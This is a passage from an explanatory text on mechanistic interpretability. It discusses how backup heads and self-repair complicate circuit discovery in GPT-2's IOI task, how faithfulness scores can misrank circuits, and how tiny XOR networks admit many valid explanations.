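JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), does not need a known primary set. Its objective borrows an idea from the rock-throwing case. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touches the bottle, then Suzy's throw makes a difference again. In a model, this means noising a set of components $M$ while *pinning* some later components $W$ to the outputs they had in the clean run, so that they cannot respond. With $p$ the clean prompt and $p'$ the corrupted one, the score is

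$$Y(p) - Y\big(p,\, h_M(p'),\, h_W(p)\big),$$

where $h_M$ and $h_W$ are the outputs of the two sets. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, ordinary noising gives the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. With pinning, averaged over different choices of $W$, the backups score 0.60 and the primaries 1.16. The order now agrees with the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned.

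Pinning works only if the backup is inactive in the clean run. In the four-component example, $b$ already has its full value there, so pinning it at that value still leaves $a$ with a score of 0. Overdetermination has to be exposed by noising $a$ and $b$ together. JuntaLearner can do this because it scores sets:

1. Give every attention head a trainable number that controls how likely it is to be drawn.
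2. Draw several sets of $k$ heads and, if desired, choose later heads to pin.
3. Noise each set and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that contribute to larger falls.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller $k$, for example 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients they accumulated during training, after limiting the influence of any single step.

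Large sets are more likely to include both a component and its substitute. The smaller sets that follow help separate heads that matter from heads that were only in the same set as those that do.

*Slaying the Hydra* also introduces a measure of necessity, called *kill*. It is the share of the total possible damage that comes from noising the circuit alone:

$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

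where $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate component noised. A value of 1 means that the incompleteness for $K = C$ is exactly zero. Values above 1 are possible. From Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of the 26 IOI heads, kill is 4.75 / 3.68, or about 1.29, because noising the remaining heads as well undoes some of the damage.

A high kill score may only mean that the circuit contains heads the model needs for every task. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore also reports a *net* score, which subtracts the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, signed EAP-IG scores were among the best on kill for four of five tasks, but their net score was negative on three, partly because many of the same heads topped the list for different tasks.

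The main experiments cover five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), one of the comparison methods, is trained by noising everything outside the circuit, so its objective is faithfulness rather than kill, which is JuntaLearner's objective. The scores below are averages over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits and no credit for values above 1.

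| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The tuned row favors JuntaLearner because it uses the highest-scoring setting for each measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods, but it is only 0.01 ahead of noising heads one at a time on kill and net, and level with it on faithfulness. On these measures, accounting for interactions improved very little on exact single-head scores. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed in large models, because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B,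 training took 14 to 16 minutes and exact noising took 97 minutes. In the two smaller models, training was slower than exact noising.

Pinning does not explain the results either, because the chosen setting for each of the three models leaves it off. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it improved the net score but lowered the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* does not settle why the models differ. Pinning probably blocks a component's normal function along with the self-repair. The S-inhibition heads act mainly by steering the name movers, so if the name movers cannot respond, the S-inhibition heads look much less important. Starting with large sets and shrinking them did help in all three models. The main experiments also rank only attention heads, so they do not cover MLP blocks that act as backups.

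### Does a backup belong to the mechanism?

These methods assume that a good circuit should include components that matter only after another component has failed. Whether a circuit should include them depends on what it is meant to explain.

One can reasonably say no. A mechanism is the computation that the intact model performs. A component that has no effect on any ordinary prompt is not part of that computation, just as Billy's rock did not break the bottle. This holds however important the component becomes after an ablation that never occurs in use. Some of what looks like a backup response may also be a side effect of the intervention, as the role of LayerNorm suggests. On this view, demanding agreement for every $K$ asks too much, because it requires a description of every damaged version of the model and not just of the computation that the intact model performs.

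Gong and colleagues argue instead that an explanation of a self-repairing model must include how the model redistributes the work when part of the circuit fails. This standard is more useful for anyone who wants to change the model. Someone told that certain heads produce a behaviour would expect removing those heads to remove it, but that prediction fails for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues apply the same standard in their test, since they judge the circuit by what happens after damage.

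The narrower standard is enough for predicting ordinary behaviour, but not for predicting the result of an edit. But the distinction between working and standby components is less sharp in practice than in the argument. The eight backups already contribute 0.57 directly in the intact model, more than a fifth of what the name movers contribute. Their response is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. The backups might therefore respond without any ablation on prompts where the name movers happen to be weak. If so, a circuit without them would be incomplete even as an account of normal use.

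The label "backup" is unreliable. Wang and colleagues applied it to eight heads whose direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after removing the name movers. That rule does not require the effect to have grown, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no growth in three of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10). These three look more like minor name movers than backups. Head 11.2 fits the label better, though unusually, since it lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 after the name movers are removed.

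This makes the scores for conditional co-ablation harder to interpret, because they count all eight heads as correct. A method that ranks heads by growth should leave out a head that does not grow, but the benchmark would count that as a mistake. One study replaces head outputs with zeros and the other with values from three-name prompts, so the same head could grow in one study and not in the other.

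## What a faithfulness score does and does not show

Researchers rarely test whether a circuit is missing backup components. They usually report only faithfulness, which measures how the network behaves after they ablate everything outside the circuit. A score of 0.9 does not mean that they have nine tenths of an explanation, and the score depends on the size of the circuit, the replacement values and how they average over prompts.

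### Scoring a method over many sizes

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help the model give the right answer. Others want to find every component that affects the answer, including those that make the right answer less likely. A circuit that scores 1.4 favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which is a good result for the first purpose but an error of 0.4 for the second.

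Their MIB benchmark therefore has two measures. Both use circuits of many sizes, so that the choice of k does not decide which method wins. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's edges, the *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

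CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). MIB approximates these areas by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joining the points with straight lines.

Here are two invented methods, measured at only four sizes:

| | 10% of edges | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
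| Method A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Method B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.29 |

Method B scores better on CPR, and method A on CMD. We would expect a curve like B's if its smaller circuits left out components like the negative name movers, which return as the circuit grows. Because the curve is 0.9 wide, a method that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 0.90, so it would also score worse than B on CPR.

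Real methods overshoot by much more than this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on MIB. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a method that averages the scores of four others had the highest CPR, 2.43, while Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection had 1.89. Edge selection did slightly better on CMD, with 0.02 against 0.03. The averaging method won on both measures for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, so the two measures do not always conflict.

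These pairs of numbers cannot describe the same circuits. Overshooting adds as much to CMD as to CPR, so a method with a CPR of 2.43 should have a CMD of at least 1.43. The circuits differ because MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which favours the right answer, and by absolute score for CMD, which includes every strong effect, positive or negative.

This distinction matters when judging a new method. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, adjusted the gradients to allow for a kind of self-repair within attention heads. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, so if two positions hold the same information, suppressing one moves attention to the other. Their method raised the average CPR from 1.56 for EAP-IG to 2.13, and reached 3.54 on IOI in Gemma-2. On CMD it did about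 as well as EAP-IG, so it did not bring the circuit's behaviour closer to the model's. Edin and colleagues suggest that their method is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which is still useful.

Both measures also give small circuits very little weight. With MIB's ten sizes, circuits that keep at least 20% of the edges account for 85% of the total weight, and those that keep 2% or less account for about 3%. Yet Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, and a person can learn little from a circuit that keeps a fifth of them. If faithfulness stayed at zero for every circuit smaller than the full model, the scores would be 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, almost exactly what random circuits score in GPT-2 small.

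### Earlier doubts about the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the hand-found IOI circuit, which had scored 87%, with different procedures. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Scores were generally lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every token position was ablated than when only the positions outside the circuit were. Depending on the combination, the score could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. When they ablated edges at specific positions, which best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, the median score was well above 100%.

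The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 83%. Dividing first gives 238%, because the second prompt alone scores 400%. Miller and colleagues found individual IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

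They argue that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies an ablation. Their clearest example is a tiny compiled model that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same on every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. An earlier comparison tested three search methods based on resampling against an answer key based on zero ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. With a matching key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

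Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should reveal nothing about how well the full model does on it.
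- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. A small transformer's circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, the only ones from GPT-2 small, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

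These tests are strict, and the equivalence test is oddly so because it counts how often the circuit does worse than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit can therefore fail by being slightly worse on every prompt, or pass despite scoring far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Both GPT-2 circuits fall short of the ideal, but they were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary subsets.

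### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A flawed score could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using pairs of circuits of exactly the same size.

They used four language-model tasks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, the documentation task, and completing acronyms. They added ten tasks from InterpBench, whose models have known circuits. To make candidates without a search algorithm, they removed some components from each published circuit and added the same number from outside it. The swaps ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions at each size. For IOI, this gave 180 candidates of 963 edges each, and 16,110 pairs to compare.

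Each candidate got two scores. The first, $F$, is ordinary faithfulness, measured by KL divergence from the model's predictions on 100 prompts, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. The second, $Q$, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's answers, right or wrong. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ is instead the share of predicted years that are late enough.) Geng and colleagues measured $F$ under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation, but always measured $Q$ under resampling. If $B$ is the circuit with the better $Q$ and $W$ the one with the worse, the pair is *misranked* when

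$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

When both scores used resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the edited pairs in the four language-model tasks. Changing the replacement values for $F$ from resampled values to zeros raised misranking on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4% of pairs, which is slightly worse than chance. The circuits wrongly ranked higher had a $Q$ about 26 percentage points lower on average than the circuits they were paired with.

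They then compared circuits from four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. Each method ran 30 times per task on different prompts and returned circuits the same size as the published one. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same method on the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked (resampling) |
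|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The resampling rates are higher for the circuits found by search than for the edited circuits, probably because the circuits found by search are harder to tell apart. On IOI, the edited circuits ranged from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, while the circuits EAP-IG found averaged 98% agreement. Using the logit difference or the probability difference instead of KL divergence gave similar rates overall.

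The last column makes the resampling result less alarming. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point loss is three answers out of 300. Two equally good circuits will rarely tie exactly, so chance decides which one scores higher. Some of the misranking between 13.2% and 24.4% is therefore likely noise. KL divergence also measures something different from agreement, since a tiny change in the logits can flip a close answer and a large change can leave a confident answer the same.

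The losses under zero ablation are much too large for this explanation. Part of the disagreement arises because $F$ and $Q$ come from different kinds of ablation, and Miller and colleagues had already described this sensitivity to the ablation method. The InterpBench models provide firmer evidence because their true circuits are known. On one InterpBench task, 72% of the altered circuits scored better than the true circuit under zero ablation, even though their agreement with the model was 61 points lower on average. Under resampling, only 1% of the altered circuits scored better than the true circuit.

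### Restoring part of the context

Geng and colleagues blame the misranking on what they call *context distortion*. A circuit's components keep their weights during the test, but receive replaced inputs and so compute different outputs. One circuit may then score higher because the replacements disrupt it less, rather than because it is closer to what the model does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search results. The circuits in each pair differed in $Q$ by at least half a point, and the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the connections outside the circuits to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. The other connections outside the circuits kept their replacement values, and both circuits stayed the same. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the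 eligible groups of connections down to 5%. A selection counted as a success only if it led to the correct ranking of the pair on both sets of prompts.

This corrected 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. Restoring about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 cases. At that level, the typical successful selection restored 17 connections into a single component.

The experiment shows that the order of two circuits can depend on a few signals outside both. It is weaker evidence that the restored order is right for the right reason. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some selections may succeed by luck, although the second set of prompts guards against this. The significance of the 96 also depends on how often the same search would turn a correct order into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could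 not have computed, so they present restoration as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

Their measure, $Q$, has a more basic limit, which they also state. It is subject to the same distortion as $F$, because it comes from running the circuit with resampled values everywhere else. $Q$ shows which circuit better reproduces the model's answers under resampling, but not which one contains the computation the model uses. There is no neutral way to run a circuit alone, since its components need some input from the rest of the network.

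### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

Agreement with the model is a weak test when the model is nearly always right. GPT-2 small gets about 0.9% of IOI prompts wrong, so a rule that always named the right person would agree with it about 99.1% of the time. A sample of 100 prompts, like the one used to compute $Q$, would contain about one that the model gets wrong.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) separates the two cases. It tests circuits on 10,000 IOI prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly and on all 884 that it gets wrong out of 100,000, and counts how often the circuit picks the same name as the model. These are the results under mean ablation:

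| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Guessing between the two names would reproduce half of the model's mistakes. All four circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right answer where the model does not. Edge Pruning's circuit has the highest faithfulness and reproduces the fewest mistakes, which fits with it favouring the right name more strongly than the model does. When the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong are combined in their natural proportions, the hand-found circuit agrees with the model 98.8% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the right name.

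Matching the model's mistakes is better evidence that a circuit shares the model's mechanism than matching its correct answers. Any computation that solves the task will match the correct answers, even if it works quite differently. To match a particular mistake, a circuit generally needs whatever caused the model's error on that prompt. Teachers who suspect two students of copying compare their wrong answers for the same reason, since students who work independently will often agree on the right ones.

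Differences in confidence could explain why a circuit reproduces more of the model's correct answers than its mistakes, since mistakes may be close calls that any small disturbance can change. To check this, the study paired right and wrong answers on which the model was about equally confident. On IOI, a gap remained for all four circuits, but its size changed by different amounts. The hand-found circuit's gap narrowed from 84 to 80 percentage points, while EAP-IG's fell from 57.4 to 39.5. Confidence explains more of the gap on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For Llama-3.1 with 2% of its edges, agreement on correct answers fell from 80% to 47% after matching, below the 55% for mistakes. The gap also does not appear on every task. On the documentation task, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69% of the model's mistakes and 66% of its correct answers.

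Increasing the weight on mistakes to half of ACDC's objective raised the share of mistakes that its IOI circuits reproduced from 9% to only 37%, and lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91%.

Adding selected components worked much better. These were attention heads at particular token positions, found by searching for additions that would make the hand-found circuit repeat the model's mistakes. On 26,000 new prompts, 63 additions raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same structure reached 41% at best. Shifting the circuit's logits towards the repeated name, by enough to lose the same number of correct answers, reached 20%.

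The added heads also reveal an effect that the original account leaves out. The object word, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", can influence which name the model chooses, even though it should not affect who receives the object. When the researchers replaced the information the added heads carried from the object word with information from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. Most of these corrections (68) disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed. This suggests that the object word can cause mistakes by altering the signal that steers the name movers away from one of the names.

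The 26-head circuit can fairly be defended as an account only of how GPT-2 small usually reaches the right answer. That defense is weaker when someone wants to use the circuit to diagnose failures, because a circuit that answers correctly where the model fails has left out the cause of the failure. A circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes may still be wrong, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* treats reproducing them as a necessary test but not a sufficient one.

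### From matching outputs to being the mechanism

It is tempting to reason that if a circuit gives the model's answers while everything else is ablated, the model must use that circuit to produce them. A model with two components is enough to show why this fails. Let $x$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Component $a$ copies $x$, component $b$ copies $x$ only when $a$ is off, and the output adds them up:

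$$a = x, \qquad b = x(1 - a), \qquad Y = 10(a + b).$$

| Run on the clean prompt | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Circuit of $a$ alone | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Circuit of $b$ alone | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Both circuits have a faithfulness of exactly 1, yet they share no components. In the intact model, only $a$ passes on $x$, and $b$ outputs 0. The test activates $b$ by ablating $a$. Testing more prompts would not reveal the problem, nor would checking the model's mistakes, because $b$ would pass on a wrong value of $x$ just as $a$ does.

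We can resolve this case by looking at the intact run, where $b$ is plainly inactive. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the backup name movers already contribute somewhat in the intact model, but their measured contribution is about three times as large when the name movers are ablated.

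## Counting every valid circuit in very small networks

In the two-component model, $a$ alone and $b$ alone both pass the faithfulness test perfectly, and the model is small enough to check both by hand. Nobody can check every candidate circuit in GPT-2 small, so a researcher who finds one faithful circuit there cannot tell how many others would have passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to test every candidate, and counted the ones that passed.

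They borrow the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together fix its parameters uniquely. The model $y = (\alpha + \beta)x$ is not identifiable. Measurements of $x$ and $y$ can establish that $\alpha + \beta = 5$, but 1 and 4 fit as well as 2 and 3, however much data we collect. By analogy, an explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers have agreed on.

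Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example when one is more detailed. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare explanations of the same behaviour that use the same kind of simplification. By their definition, two such explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### A network with 18 connections

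The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Méloux and colleagues trained it on zeros and ones with a little random noise until it perfectly computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Such a network has 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 18 connections. A circuit either keeps or drops each one, so there are at most $2^{18}$ = 262,144 circuits, and a computer can run them all. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the corresponding number has 9,781 digits.

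### Starting from the circuit

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. The first, which they call "where-then-what", finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran each circuit on its own, with every other neuron and connection deleted, and kept the 85 that made no errors on the XOR data.

They then tried to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a first-layer neuron has these activations (the numbers are invented):

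| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

To read the neuron as a gate, we choose a cutoff and count every activation above it as 1. A cutoff of 0.3 makes the neuron an OR gate, 0.7 makes it an AND gate, and 0.55 makes it a copy of the first input. The search tries every choice, moves on to the next layer, and drops a reading if a later neuron's activations do not separate cleanly under it. Because the choices multiply from neuron to neuron, the 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

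### Starting from the algorithm

The second search, "what-then-where", proposes an algorithm and then looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas on this network:

$$\text{XOR} = (A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND } (A \text{ NAND } B),$$

$$\text{XOR} = (\text{NOT } A \text{ AND } B) \text{ OR } (A \text{ AND NOT } B).$$

NAND means "not both". The formulas have the same output for every input, but their intermediate values differ:

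| $A$, $B$ | $A$ OR $B$ | $A$ NAND $B$ | NOT $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ AND NOT $B$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first formula, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) lead to identical intermediate values, so the last step has no information about which input was 1. In the second formula, the intermediate values still distinguish the two cases. The two explanations therefore imply opposite answers to whether the network keeps track of which input was 1.

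To test whether certain neurons hold an intermediate value, researchers replace that value with its value on another input, in both the formula and the network. For example, they run the first formula on the input 0, 0 but set "$A$ OR $B$" to 1, its value on the input 0, 1. The formula's output changes from 0 to 1. If the chosen neurons hold "$A$ OR $B$", giving them their activations from 0, 1 should change the network's output in the same way. The share of these swaps on which the two outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

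Méloux and colleagues found 159 assignments of neurons to intermediate values with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each of the two formulas tested. They call these mappings minimal, and when one perfect mapping is nested inside another, they count only one. Testing more formulas would probably raise the total, since they list 56 for XOR at this depth. Even with two formulas, the searches together produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

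### Wider networks and more tasks

Next, Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on various logic gates, varying the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

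The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search in these experiments covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. The median count rises with width, but so does the number of possible circuits, from about a thousand sets of connections at width two to about a trillion at width five. The rising median therefore doesn't mean that a randomly chosen circuit is more likely to work in a wider network.

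Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect, reducing the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six gates at once, with a separate output for each. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but further changes were not significant. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with several tasks has to use its neurons more efficiently.

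They also tried a more realistic task, telling handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST image collection. The network for this task has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons and one output, so it has far too many connections to search. They cut it at the first three-neuron layer, ran the images through the front part, and used the resulting activations as inputs to the back part. The back part has only 21 connections, and the search found 3,209 valid circuits in it.

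If the front part of the network contains a valid circuit, any of the 3,209 can continue it, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits; otherwise it has none. The entire front part reproduces its own output exactly, so it counts as a valid circuit if a circuit may keep every connection there. But the resulting 3,209 circuits would share all 117,120 of the front part's connections and differ only among the last 21. The experiment therefore shows that a valid circuit need not be unique in a larger network, but not that the alternatives differ by much.

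### How different are the circuits?

The 85 perfect XOR circuits may also have a lot in common. A working circuit often still works after a connection is added. If one small circuit still works with any combination of six extra connections, it alone accounts for $2^6 = 64$ perfect circuits, so all 85 could be variations on two or three small circuits.

*How far can observation take us*, part of a series of posts on choosing between circuits, repeats the search on another tiny XOR network. Many of the perfect circuits it describes do not contain one another, and some have the same neurons and the same number of connections but different wiring, so they cannot all come from adding connections to one core circuit. On the other hand, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that simplifying the task left small networks with a single causal pathway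 but increasingly redundant circuits. This suggests that a network can have many valid circuits even when it has only one causal pathway.

The logic-gate readings need even more caution, since some of the 45,543 may conflict only because the method forces a graded value into 0 or 1. In the invented example, OR and AND are both coarse descriptions of one neuron whose activation rises with the number of inputs that are on. Someone who reported the four activations would not have to choose between OR and AND.

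Another limitation is that Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else deleted. For later layers this is the same as zero ablation, so different circuits might pass if tested with patching, as happened in Miller and colleagues' compiled model.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a later post in the series, tries patching on the tiny XOR network. It treats a circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings, then combines clean values in one with corrupted values in the other. Several sets of neurons had perfect scores on tests of the circuit's own effect, but tests of the surroundings' effect singled out one set. Earlier attempts to separate the leading candidates by their outputs alone had failed, even with noisy inputs and with values far outside the training range, such as 10 instead of 1.

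Patching still left more than one circuit, because the selected neurons could be connected in several ways that all had the same score. This is one network tested on four inputs, so the result shows at most that the choice of test matters and that patching doesn't always determine which connections belong in the circuit.

Another fair objection is that these networks are larger than the task requires. XOR needs only two hidden neurons, and the main example has six. The results changed with network width and with the number of tasks, and both changes suggest that spare capacity produces many of the alternative circuits. Even the narrowest networks had four hidden neurons, so the experiments didn't test a network without spare capacity. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak correlation between sparsity-inducing methods and uniqueness,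 so training for sparsity may not help much.

It is hard to predict from these results whether language models would have more or fewer valid explanations. They are far wider than these networks, which should increase the number, but they also learn far more tasks, which should reduce it. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why. Redundancy does occur in pretrained language models. When Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve selected neurons, 17 of 28 cases had two subsets that shared no neurons but each flipped the answer.

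### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that having several explanations is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network, and several explanations could do that equally well. They mention a dispute over a method whose interventions may activate normally dormant pathways. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still support prediction and control. In a summary of their paper, Méloux and colleagues add that non-uniqueness is a problem if people expect interpretability to provide understanding.

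Even on the pragmatic view, finding one circuit may not be enough, because a circuit that predicts the output may be little help in controlling it, as with the backup heads. In the two-component model, deleting only $a$ or only $b$ leaves the output at 10, so someone who has found one circuit and wants to switch the behaviour off has a practical reason to look for the other.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and questions whether a network has a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and expect the best choice to depend on the researcher's purpose.

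This is convincing for explanations that differ in level or purpose, but Méloux and colleagues' two XOR formulas explain the network at the same level and for the same purpose. A pluralist could still say that both are right, because different neurons in one network might carry out each formula. In that case, "the network combines an OR with a NAND" would be true but incomplete, and a researcher who stopped at the first perfect match would not know that anything was missing.

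### Why not choose the sparsest circuit?

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments, although preferring the circuit with the fewest parts seems like a natural way to break ties. They also ask whether it is reasonable to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. "Sparsest" is ambiguous too, since a circuit from which nothing can be removed may still be larger than another circuit that works.

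Ordinary training rewards a network for correct outputs, not for using as few parts as possible, so the smallest circuit that can do the task may not be the one the network uses. In the two-component model, the circuit containing only $b$ is as small as a circuit can be, but $b$ does nothing in the intact run.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria instead. An explanation could be required to account for every state of the network, to justify causally each part it leaves out, and to pass several different kinds of test. But they are unsure whether uniqueness is achievable, and point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are based on different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

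For the algorithm-first search, at least, the answer depends heavily on what researchers assume about how networks store information. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. They reached an IIA of 100% on the IOI task with randomly initialized language models. A mapping that powerful can perform the computation attributed to the network. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result, but there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

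## Finding several low-overlap circuits in one language model

Méloux and colleagues could count every valid circuit only because their networks were tiny. In a language model, researchers can instead search for a second circuit that differs as much as possible from the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, published in May 2026, reports such a search in GPT-2 small. The search found two circuits that each answer every IOI test prompt correctly but share only 4.1% of their combined edges.

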